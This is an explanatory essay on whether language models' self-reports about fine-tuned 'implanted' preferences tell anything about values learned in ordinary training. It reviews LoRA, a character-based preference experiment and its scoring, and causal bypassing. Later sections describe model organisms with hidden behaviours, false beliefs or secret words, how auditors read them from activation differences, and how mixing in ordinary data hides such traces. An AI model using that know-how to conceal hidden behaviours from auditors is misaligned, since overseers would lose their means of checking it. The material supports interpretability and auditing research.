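# Do self-report results from fine-tuned preferences carry over to the values a language model learned in ordinary training?

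## What implanted preferences are and why results on them may not carry over

In research on large language models, a self-report is a model's statement about its own tendencies, preferences or internal processing. For example, a chatbot can say whether quiet or floor space matters more to it in a flat, but its answer may not match how it chooses between two flats. Researchers want to know when such answers can be trusted, especially about the values a model acquired in ordinary training, since no one wrote those values down.

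Much of the controlled evidence on self-report comes from *implanted preferences*, which researchers deliberately fine-tune into a model, so they know what the preferences are. A *native preference* is one the model learned in ordinary training, where no experimenter chose it. Studies of implanted preferences can show how well a model describes them, but whether the results carry over to native preferences depends on how alike the two kinds are.

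### How training puts preferences into a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it) so that it better predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. The tastes and opinions in that text can influence the model's later choices. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form, in which the data are pairs of a context x and a target y, and training raises the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), the log-probability of each target token given the context and the preceding target tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that get better ratings.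 Developers call everything after pretraining post-training. A native preference results from all these stages together, and usually nobody can identify the examples that produced it.

To implant a preference, researchers take a finished model and give it one more round of supervised fine-tuning. They could let this round change every weight, but for a large model that is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper method that Hu and colleagues proposed. Take one weight matrix W in the network, with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into an output vector h. Ordinarily h = Wx. With LoRA,

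h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Fine-tuning leaves W unchanged and adjusts only the two small matrices, A (r rows and k columns) and B (d rows and r columns), where r is the rank. The constant α scales the adapter, which is the added product BA. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing.

A reduces the k entries of x to r numbers, and B spreads those r numbers over the d entries of the output. The adapter can therefore respond to at most r directions in the input and change the output along at most r directions. At rank 1, it responds to a single direction in the input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, an unrestricted change has about 151 million free numbers and a rank-8 change has about 197,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task. As r approaches the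 full rank of W, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning.

This limit applies to each matrix, though, and an adapter usually covers many matrices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) put rank-8 adapters on every linear layer of the open Qwen3 models and taught each model the tastes of 100 fictitious characters at once. The models' choices came to follow those tastes closely, so a low-rank implant can hold many preferences. It is still a bounded addition to the model's weights that an experimenter can subtract, whereas native preferences have no such boundary.

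### Why researchers implant preferences at all

Suppose a model reports that it gives privacy a heavy weight when it recommends software. No developer set a number for privacy, so there is no known value to check the report against. A researcher can still infer one from behaviour by showing the model many pairs of products, recording its choices, and fitting the *attribute weights* that best predict them. An attribute weight is a number for how strongly one feature of an option pushes the choice for or against it. This method works for native preferences as well as implanted ones, but a match between the report and the fitted weights may have nothing to do with self-knowledge.

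Most people like quiet flats, so a model trained on their writing will tend to choose quiet flats and to write that quiet matters. Its choices and reports can agree without either depending on the other. In this *common-sense confound*, the report is accurate because it is a good guess about what most people, or most models, would prefer. Atkinson and colleagues saw a likely case of it. Before any fine-tuning on preferences, every Qwen3 model they tested except the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) described its choices better than chance, and the bigger models did so more clearly. They hypothesize that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

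Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that human raters in RLHF may reward or discourage particular claims a model makes about itself. A model that denies having preferences may do so because raters liked the denial. Perez and Long conclude that the self-reports of existing models are not evidence about internal states, both for this reason and because the models imitate human text.

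Implanting random preferences gives experimenters known values to check a model's self-reports against, and makes those values hard to guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, for example, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) drew attribute weights at random for characters such as Macbeth, who shops for condos, and fine-tuned models on the characters' choices without ever showing the models the weights. Macbeth is as likely to want a cramped condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings, so common sense doesn't help a model guess which he prefers.

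The same design also limits the method. An implanted preference has to be arbitrary, or the model could guess it, and it has to be recent, because an experimenter can only add it to a model that already exists. It is also narrow, consisting of a handful of numbers that apply to one character and one kind of purchase and that a simple regression can recover. A native value, such as a leaning towards caution, differs in all three respects. It largely agrees with what people write, it formed alongside everything else in the model, and it affects thousands of different situations. The experimenter can't simply make the implant more natural, because the model could then guess it, as it could if Macbeth were given an ordinary taste for high ceilings.

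### From self-prediction to implants

This work builds on a research programme proposed by Perez and Long. They wanted to know whether AI systems have desires, pain or conscious experience, but nobody can check a model's answers to those questions. They therefore proposed training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as whether the model could perform a given task, whether it wrote a given passage, and which part of the input most influenced its answer. The researchers would hold back whole categories of question during training and test the model on those. If it did well even on categories unlike the ones it had trained on, they would have some reason to hope that the skill also extended to questions about desire.

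Perez and Long hope that a model trained to report accurately on itself will also do so on questions whose answers researchers can't check. They warn that it may instead fall back on habits from earlier training, giving answers that resemble human text or that raters would have liked. The same problem applies to preferences, because researchers test self-reports on implanted preferences, where they know the answers, but want to use them to learn about native preferences, where they don't.

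In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of the training idea. They asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. They checked the predictions by giving the model the same prompt in a separate conversation. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 such questions about itself and a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the first, then tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles exchanged, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6%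 on GPT-4o, so the advantage did not come from one model being stronger. More data did not close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In the literature, a model is said to have *privileged access* if it predicts or explains itself better than another model trained on the same data about it. The comparison matters because a model can be accurate about itself using only evidence that other models could use too. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) studied models' reports of their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model that has just written a wild sentence tends to report a high temperature, but another model can infer the same thing from the prompt and the sentence. The model reporting on itself was no more accurate than the other model.

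Binder and colleagues mostly tested native behaviour, so the limits of their results matter here as much as the main result. Before the fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always picks the most common answer. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that this leaves open whether models have the ability without training for it. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared on the behaviour that looks most like a disposition, which was whether Llama would abandon its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. The wider evidence on privileged access is also mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

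Another experiment by Binder and colleagues resembled implanting a preference. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new data contained no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

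All of this concerns outputs, and a model can predict a property of its output by working out the answer internally and then reading off that property. Binder and colleagues suggest this self-simulation as the mechanism, but it need not reveal *why* the model answers as it does. Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to that question in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). As Plunkett and colleagues describe the study, Betley's group fine-tuned models on examples of, for example, risk-seeking choices, with no text that called the model risk-seeking, and then asked the models about themselves. The models named their new tendency with significant accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues allow that the models may have had some access to the tendency, or that the training that instilled risk-seeking may also have instilled a habit of describing oneself as risk-seeking. Their own study kept the design but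 replaced the broad tendency with precise random weights.

### Correct reports, grounded reports and validity

Atkinson and colleagues have separate terms for the two readings of the Betley result. *Faithfulness* means that the weights a model reports match the weights inferred from its choices, and researchers usually express the match as a correlation. *Grounding* means that the same internal process produces both the choices and the report. A report can be faithful without being grounded. If fine-tuning gave a model a habit of choosing quiet washing machines and, separately, a stored sentence saying that it likes quiet ones, its report would be accurate, but changing only the habit would not change the report. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a correct confabulator.

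Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for introspection in the strong sense but not sufficient, since self-simulation would also produce it. They consider the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but say a model could produce the same result by looking up a stored fact about itself.

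A study has *internal validity* if its result has the cause the experimenters claim for it. Here, that means the report is accurate because of the implanted preference, not because of a lucky guess or a leak in the prompt. A study has *external validity* if its finding holds outside the conditions of the experiment, which here means for native as well as implanted preferences. Random implants are very good for internal validity, but the features that make them so also put external validity in doubt, and careful controls within the experiment don't remove that doubt.

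Singh and colleagues write that fine-tuning may solve a self-report task by installing a mechanism specific to that task. The experiment would then show what researchers can induce in a model, but not what the model could already do. Atkinson and colleagues studied LoRA adapters and preferences that are a weighted sum of five attributes, and they say it is an open question whether their findings extend to complex reports that nobody can verify.

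### Three suspected differences, and which way they cut

Three differences between implanted and native preferences seem most likely to matter. One is salience: a random preference goes against what the rest of the training text would lead one to expect, so it may stand out inside the model in a way that an ordinary preference does not. Another is recency, since the implant is usually the last thing that training changed, with little or nothing laid over it afterwards. The third is localisation, meaning that an adapter confines the implant to a few directions in chosen layers, whereas ordinary training could spread a native preference across the whole network. (For OpenAI's models this last difference is hard to assess from outside. As Binder and colleagues note, the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.)

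Before dismissing a result because implanted preferences differ from native ones, we need to know whether the difference makes the implanted ones easier or harder to report.

If implanted preferences are easier to report than native values, a model that describes its implants well may still fail on its native values, so success is only weak evidence that it can report them. Failure is strong evidence that it can't, because a model that cannot report a conspicuous, recent and compact preference is unlikely to report one that is none of these. If implants are harder to report, success on them is strong evidence that the model can report its native values too, and failure is weak evidence that it can't, since it might still manage the easier case.

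A positive result on implanted preferences is therefore more likely to carry over to native ones if implants are harder to report, and a negative result is more likely to carry over if they are easier. Some of the three differences may make implants harder to report while others make them easier. Common sense can also help a model report its native preferences correctly, but it cannot help with a random implant. The experiment was meant to exclude reports that are right only by common sense, so the comparison should be between grounded reports of implanted preferences and grounded reports of native ones. A raw score on native preferences mixes grounded reports with guesses.

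The argument also depends on a model using the same mechanism to report both kinds of preference, so that the difficulty of reporting them can be compared. That comparison fails if fine-tuning creates a separate mechanism, as Singh and colleagues suspect it may. A model could then describe Macbeth's taste in condos by retrieving a fact stored during fine-tuning, but have no such fact stored about its own tendency towards caution. In that case, neither success nor failure at reporting Macbeth's taste would be evidence about whether the model can report its own tendency.

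## How the standard experiment instils preferences and scores self-reports

The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is the usual template for measuring self-report on implanted preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues have since reproduced its basic result on the open Qwen3 models. The design of the experiment affects external validity because it determines what sort of preference the model has to describe and what counts as an accurate description.

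### Fifty choices for each of 100 characters

Plunkett and colleagues began with 100 kinds of purchase, each made by a different character. Macbeth, for example, picks a condo, and Jason Bourne picks a central vacuum system. Every purchase has five numerical attributes, such as suction power, noise level, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency for the vacuum systems. The researchers generated this material with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lightly curated it by hand. They then drew five attribute weights per character at random between −100 and +100. A positive weight means that the character wants more of the attribute, a negative weight means less, and the attribute counts more the further its weight is from zero.

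The experiment turns weights into a choice by putting each attribute on a scale from 0 (the lowest value on offer) to 1 (the highest), multiplying each scaled value by its weight and adding the five products. The character takes the option with the higher total. Suppose Macbeth has the weights below and must choose between two condos. The last two columns show possible reports of his weights.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B | Informed report | Uninformed report |
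|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 50 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −20 | 50 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 40 | 30 |
| Quiet | −100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −70 | 20 |
| Closeness to a park | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 30 | 40 |

Condo A scores 40 − 8 + 18 − 30 + 6 = 26, and condo B scores 56 − 24 + 2 − 50 + 4 = −12, so Macbeth chooses A. He gives up some floor area to get a noisier place with lower ceilings and more light.

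The researchers produced 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on them. Each example asked the model to imagine that it was a character, for example Jason Bourne, and described two vacuum systems in ordinary units. One might have 597 air watts of suction, a noise level of 68 decibels and a 45-foot hose, and the other 926 air watts, 65 decibels and a 31-foot hose. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and the training target was the letter of the system that Bourne's weights favoured. With OpenAI's default settings, training went through the examples three times in batches of ten, for a total of 1,500 updates.

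The model has to infer 100 sets of preferences at once from choices alone, without confusing, for example, Bourne's preferences about vacuum cleaners with Macbeth's about condos.

### Inferring the weights a model uses

Fine-tuning may not fully instil the intended preferences. If Macbeth's weight for quiet is −100 but the model chooses as though it were −60, then the accurate self-report is −60, not −100. The experiment therefore needs to compare the report with both the *target weights*, which the researchers chose, and the *used weights*, which best explain what the trained model does.

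To estimate the used weights, Plunkett and colleagues gave the trained model fresh choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression to its answers. In this kind of model, the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅)))

where d₁ is the difference between A and B on the first attribute, divided by that attribute's range, and β₁ is the used weight for it. For Macbeth's two condos the differences are −0.2, −0.4, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.2. When the weighted sum is zero, both options are equally likely, and as it grows, A becomes more likely. Fitting means finding the β values that agree best with the model's answers, with a pull towards zero from a standard normal prior. These values are not on the scale from −100 to 100, but that makes no difference to a correlation.

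The used weights summarise behaviour, and different internal procedures can produce the same summary. For example, a model might compare condos on quiet alone and look at floor area only to break near-ties. The regression would still return five weights, including a large negative one for quiet, and a report close to those weights would score well even though the model never computes a weighted sum of the five attributes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) accordingly classes the study as a test of whether models can describe features of their own output distributions, which it treats as related to, but distinct from, explaining internal computations. Plunkett and colleagues, however, describe the weights as features of internal processes.

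In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and co-authors ran five studies in which people made choices and then reported how they believed they had made them. Their method allows for people using different strategies, whereas the regression for the language models always assumes a weighted sum.

### Asking for a report and scoring it

To get a report, Plunkett and colleagues show the model a pair of options as before, but ask how heavily it weighted each of the five attributes on a scale from −100 to 100. The model must reply with only five labelled numbers, without stating its decision or writing out any reasoning. Each character gets ten report prompts, all in separate contexts, so the model cannot see its earlier choices or reports.

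The score is the Pearson correlation between reported and used weights. For each attribute, take the weight's distance from the average weight and the report's distance from the average report. Multiply the two distances, add up the products, and divide by a number that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(wᵢ − w̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²)

If the model has learned Macbeth's weights exactly, the weights average −6 and the informed report averages 8, so r = 13,940 / √(18,320 × 11,080), or .98.

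The uninformed report in the table is what someone might guess knowing nothing about Macbeth, since most people like space, high ceilings, light, quiet and parks. It has the wrong sign for ceiling height and for quiet, the attribute Macbeth cares about most. Its correlation is still r = 2,140 / √(18,320 × 680), or .61, because its lowest number happens to fall on the attribute with the lowest weight, and one of its two highest numbers falls on the attribute with the highest weight.

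With only five pairs of numbers, such accidents are common. If weights and reports were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of .61 or more would turn up about once in seven tries. Plunkett and colleagues therefore pool all 100 characters, which gives 500 pairs. Correlations between unrelated numbers then have a standard deviation of only about .045, or about .10 if the five weights of each character are so dependent on one another that they count as a single observation. Even then, a pooled correlation of .5 is about five standard deviations above zero.

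A correlation stays the same if all the reported weights are halved or a constant is added to them. For example, if a model halved Macbeth's true weights and added 50, it would report 90, 30, 60, 0 and 55. These numbers correlate perfectly with the true weights, but they wrongly imply that Macbeth likes high ceilings and doesn't mind quiet. Pooling doesn't fix this, because the pooled correlation would also be perfect if the model changed every character's weights in the same way. A high r is evidence that the model gets the relative weights right, but the signs need a separate check.

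### What the models reported

The first experiment tested the models straight after preference training. The second added a round of training on correct reports.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Used against target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported against used weights, no training in reporting | .54 | .50 |
| Reports from the models before preference training | .10 | −.01 |
| Reported against used weights on held-out characters, after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |

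Both models learned most of what the researchers tried to teach them. Plunkett and colleagues think the remaining deviations from the target weights plausibly reflect common-sense biases, such as expecting most people to want a larger condo. Errors in estimating the models' actual weights from a limited number of choices would also lower the correlation with the target weights.

The reports were much less accurate than the choices. A correlation of .54 means that reported and used weights share about 29% of their variance, and a correlation of .50 means they share 25%. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, someone who used the reports to tell which of two attributes a model weights more highly would be right about two times in three at a correlation of .5, compared with one in two by guessing. The reports are therefore informative about the model, but they are a poor basis for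 trusting any single statement it makes.

In the second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and then asked about the other 50. They had drawn each character's weights independently, so memorising the answers for one character could not help with another. The correlation still rose to about .75, which raises the success rate in the two-attribute comparison to roughly 77%. The same training also improved reports about characters with no implanted preferences, which bears more directly on native preferences.

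It's less clear what the models learned in this second round. They may have become better at accessing the weights they use. They may also have learned to stop mixing common sense into their answers, since the training examples were full of characters who want noisy homes or weak vacuum cleaners. This would raise the correlation even if a model's knowledge of its own weights stayed the same. But the effect would have to be large, because to lower a correlation of .75 to .50, common-sense guesses unrelated to the used weights would need 1.25 times the variance of everything else in the report.

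Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people. The highest recorded correlation between people's reported and true weights is about .80, from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. The models' figures are close to this, but the tasks differ. People in such a study report preferences they already had, and knowing what most people like can help them. That knowledge doesn't help the models, because they had to report randomly assigned weights.

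### What the design rules out

Common sense can't account for much of the result. The same models gave nearly worthless reports before preference training, so whatever made the later reports accurate came from the 5,000 choices. The researchers score reports against the used weights, which include some common sense wherever the model fell back on its expectations of a character instead of following the target. A report could match that part by guesswork. But the untrained GPT-4o's correlation of .10 corresponds to 1% of the variance, against 29% after training, so this effect is too small to matter here.

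The models also couldn't infer the weights by reading their own choices. That would make an accurate report easy, just as someone who has bought three noisy flats in a row can conclude that quiet doesn't matter much to them. The separate contexts remove the record of earlier choices, and the model can answer only with five numbers, so it can't write out trial choices first. It could still make a few comparisons internally before it answers.

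The models also couldn't repeat a sentence from the fine-tuning data, because the data never state any of the weights. They were trained only on examples of choices and had to describe the rule behind them. Plunkett and colleagues conclude from these controls that the models must have some privileged self-knowledge. But the experiment doesn't test privileged access as Binder and colleagues define it, because it doesn't compare each model with a second model trained on data about the first.

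Such a comparison would be awkward to set up here. Binder and colleagues could train GPT-4o on facts about Llama's behaviour without training it to behave like Llama. In this experiment, the natural training data about the first model are Macbeth's choices, and a second model trained on them would also acquire Macbeth's preferences. The two models would differ only where one had learned the weights imperfectly.

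### Causal bypassing

The controls do not show how the knowledge gets from the training data into the report. Plunkett and colleagues concede that the fine-tuning that instilled the preference weights may also have trained the model to describe them correctly without introspecting. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named the general problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

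To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers usually change the state and check whether the report changes too. *Causal bypassing* happens when the intervention makes the report accurate through a causal path that doesn't include the state. In this experiment, the intervention is fine-tuning, and the state is whatever in the network makes the model pick noisy condos for Macbeth. If fine-tuning also taught the model, separately, that Macbeth dislikes quiet, and the model relied on that fact for its report, it would be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator. The correlation would be as high as if the model had examined how it chooses.

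The problem also arises outside fine-tuning. Morris and Plunkett describe how a hint in a prompt can influence a model's answer and also lead the model to mention the hint, without the influence causing the mention. The same problem occurs with steering vectors, which are fixed directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. If they add one for "bread" and the model reports that it is thinking about bread, the vector may just have made it talk about bread. Betley and colleagues had the same doubt about their own risk-seeking models.

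Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that seemed to avoid the problem. Jack Lindsey added steering vectors to the activations of Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A vector for text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of injection, so they saw no way for it to produce the answer "yes" except through the altered state. A reader commenting on the post suggested that a vector for "ocean" may incline the model to mention the ocean a little later, and that claiming to detect a thought gives it a chance to do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model would also get to name a concept if it answered "no", and the results were similar. The reader called this decent evidence but still wanted more experiments, and the post now includes a note that even Lindsey's test might not avoid the problem.

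Implanted preferences are a harder case than Lindsey's, because his argument depends on the vector and the answer being about different things. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices teaches the model about Macbeth and quiet, which are also what the report is about, so it is easy to imagine the training shaping the report directly.

The model may also use a single stored fact for both tasks. It might look up "Macbeth dislikes quiet" when it picks a condo and again when it reports the weights. Deleting that fact would change both the choices and the reports, so the reports would be grounded in the sense of Atkinson and colleagues. But the model would be recalling a fact about Macbeth, without needing to observe how it makes a decision. Success on such implants would carry over only to native preferences that the model stores in the same way, and it may not store a general leaning towards caution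 that way.

Morris and Plunkett give a related reason for wanting grounded reports. Training can't supply stored self-knowledge for every situation a model will meet, so a model that relies on such knowledge may describe itself wrongly in unfamiliar situations. A report that depends on the state it describes could in principle still be accurate in those situations.

### Whose preferences the models report

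The preferences in this experiment belong to 100 characters, including Macbeth and Thor. The prompt asks how heavily "you" weighted each attribute, but tells the model to imagine being one of these characters. A person who had read through 50 of Macbeth's purchases could also say, without introspection, that Macbeth dislikes quiet. The model may likewise have learned the fine-tuning examples as information about somebody else, in which case the correlation of .5 would measure how well it learns about characters from their behaviour.

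Plunkett and colleagues used role-play to help keep 100 sets of preferences distinct and to avoid a conflict with post-training, in which models may have learned to deny having preferences of their own. In a later summary of the work, they say the characters aren't critical because they found similar results in similar experiments where the model chose for itself, but they give no figures. If the finding holds up, models can also describe implanted preferences that aren't attached to a character, which removes the simplest version of the objection.

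A model that can describe Macbeth's tastes may not be able to report the assistant's own values as easily. But Betley and colleagues found that models trained with different policies for different personas could attribute each policy to the right persona. If the network tracks the ordinary assistant's tendencies as it does any other persona's, it may use the same ability to describe Macbeth's tastes and the assistant's, and the role-play would do little harm to external validity.

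Human raters never taught the models what Macbeth should say about his taste in condos, so no trained answer interferes when researchers ask about it. When they ask about the assistant's own values, however, the model may repeat whatever raters rewarded, a problem that Perez and Long raised. In this respect Macbeth's preference weights are easier to report than native values, so success with Macbeth is weaker evidence that models can report their native values.

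## Checking whether the implanted preference is unusually conspicuous

An implanted preference is *salient* to the extent that it shows in a model's outputs and activations (the numbers the network computes while processing text) when the input is unrelated to it. Suppose a model that has learned Macbeth's taste in condos reads the opening of a football report. The preference is salient if the model's activations still represent condos, or if the model starts writing about ceiling heights.

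If an implanted preference produces a constant internal signal, it could be easier for the model to report than a native preference, such as a leaning towards caution, which may produce no such signal.

Most measurements of salience come from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods on them. A model with an implanted preference is one example, but many model organisms have something else implanted, such as a false belief or a hidden rule.

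### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give the same text to a model before and after fine-tuning and subtract one set of activations from the other. At token position j, the difference is

δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)

where hⱼ is the output of the network's middle layer. They compute it for the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary text and average the results at each position. Both models read the same words, so much of what the words contribute cancels out, and averaging over thousands of unrelated passages removes most of the rest. What remains is whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the text.

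This average difference is a long list of numbers, which the researchers turn into words with two existing tools. The *logit lens* passes it through the network's final step, which normally scores every possible next token, and shows which tokens score highest. *Patchscope* uses a prompt that repeats each item (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference, and the model continues the pattern with a word that matches the inserted numbers. Patchscope gave the clearer results.

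They also used the average difference as a steering vector, adding it at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday prompts. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

The study covers 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents containing false claims, for example about how to bake cakes. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, which also made them misbehave more generally. Six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had learned a strong preference for cats.

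Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, at whichever position gave the best result. A language model judged the relevance, and it counted more tokens as relevant than two other judges the researchers tried. But with all three judges, many more relevant tokens came from the differences between the two models' activations than from either model's activations alone.

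The researchers tested whether these readings were informative by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. Other agents could only chat with the models. A separate language model, given the right answer, graded each guess from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens and steered answers, plus 5 prompts of its own | 91% | 30% |
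| Decoded tokens and steered answers only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers, plus 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a false-fact organism, an agent only had to identify the topic, such as cake baking. Higher grades required specific claims, such as the false oven temperature. Even the best-equipped agent reached a grade of 4 for fewer than a third of the organisms. Minder and colleagues say the readings made the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but the ratio is that large because agents without the readings almost never succeeded.

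A trace that contained only the topic wouldn't help a model describe Macbeth's taste in condos, because the prompt already names Macbeth and the five attributes. To help with self-report, the trace would have to contain the sign and size of each attribute's weight.

The cat-loving organism is the closest of the 33 to an implanted preference of this kind. Its training data contained only sequences of numbers, but Patchscope still returned "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the agent identified the love of cats without prompting the model. A trace can therefore contain the content of a preference as well as the vocabulary of the training data. But this is only one organism, and its single preference is much simpler than 500 random weights, so the result may not extend to them.

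### Why the trace forms

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them a little better by learning a constant bias towards cakes. That bias then remains when the model processes text about something else.

They tested this by removing the trace. Let δ̄ be the average difference at one position. At each token they replaced the fine-tuned activation with

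h̃ = P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ̄. The replacement resets that part to its value in the original model and leaves everything else as it was after fine-tuning.

In all three models they tested, this made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse. In two of them, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, it also improved predictions of unrelated text, as the overfitting account implies. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions of unrelated text got slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers did the same with unrelated directions.

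If this account is right, the standard experiment should leave a much weaker trace of the preferences themselves. All 5,000 examples show a character choosing between two products, so a model may come to lean towards shopping or two-way choices in general. But only 50 examples involve Macbeth, and the other characters have different random weights, so a constant lean towards noisy condos would not help the model predict what Jason Bourne will choose.

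Measurements on similar organisms support this. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined Pando, a suite of small Gemma models that recommend for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule, such as buying any car from 2010 or earlier. As in the standard experiment, each prompt lists a product's attributes and the model learns to give a one-word answer. Wang and colleagues repeated the Patchscope measurement and found that 0% to 4.9% of the decoded tokens were relevant to what the model had learned. On their scale, where 100% means no readable trace, these organisms score 95% or more, while organisms trained on documents with false facts about cakes score about 75% to 78%.

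The two groups differ in more than the variety of their examples. They have different base models, and the cake organisms learned to predict whole documents while the car organisms learned only the answers. But the standard experiment also trains only on the answers, so it is much more like the car organisms. Outside researchers can't check GPT-4o directly, but they could measure the trace in the open Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues trained.

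### Whether ordinary training leaves a comparable trace

An implant's readable trace is unusual only if ordinary training doesn't leave one too. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for five false facts in two models, using the model from before post-training as the baseline. The difference then included everything that had turned the base model into a chat model, as well as the implant. The trace was less pronounced, but the agent still identified the implant about as well as before.

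They also examined chat training without an implant and found that it left little or nothing their tools could read. Training a model for a particular professional domain left weaker but partly readable traces. They conclude that narrow fine-tuning signals "completely overpower" those of chat training, and that such organisms are therefore unrealistic stand-ins for the effects of post-training.

This is good evidence that some implants are more salient than post-training as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single native preference, because the method detects only what is active in the model whatever text it is processing. A leaning towards caution might be strong when someone asks about a risky investment but inactive when the text is about football, so averaging over unrelated passages would miss it. Chat training also covers many topics, so there may be no single word that the tools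 could return to describe it.

Minder and colleagues recommend making model organisms more realistic by mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning set, as long as the model still learns the implant. They added passages of ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. One passage for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. At one passage per document, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting, and at two per document, steering barely changed the topic of the answers.

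The mixing also weakened the implants, so the models believed the false facts less firmly. The loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace had also disappeared fastest, and much smaller in the other two models. Anyone who uses this remedy before a self-report test has to measure the implant again after the mixing, because a less accurate report might only mean that the model had learned less.

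### Implants that show in what a model writes

Implants can also be conspicuous in a model's outputs. As Wang and colleagues note, a June 2026 audit of released organisms found that many follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Coherence fell in almost every organism audited, across model sizes. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, mostly held up, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop in coherence.

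The auditors also found organisms that mentioned their training data unprompted. These came from AuditBench, a public set of models with hidden behaviours, and had been trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI model and a fictional laboratory. Of 18,584 completions from the organisms built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 15.2% mentioned one of the fictional names. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. That would mean about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour for no apparent reason.

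Another group of researchers reported similar leaks in many other public organisms. They generated many completions from each organism and ranked them by how much more probable they were under the organism than under a reference model. Text revealing the implanted behaviour often appeared among the top 10 or 100 completions, sometimes word for word from the training data.

The model writes these leaks itself, so they look more like self-reports than anything decoded from its activations does. But the AuditBench documents described the behaviour in words, so the model may be repeating them. The standard experiment rules out such repetition, but an experimenter who implants a value using documents about it should check for leaks before counting a correct answer as a self-report.

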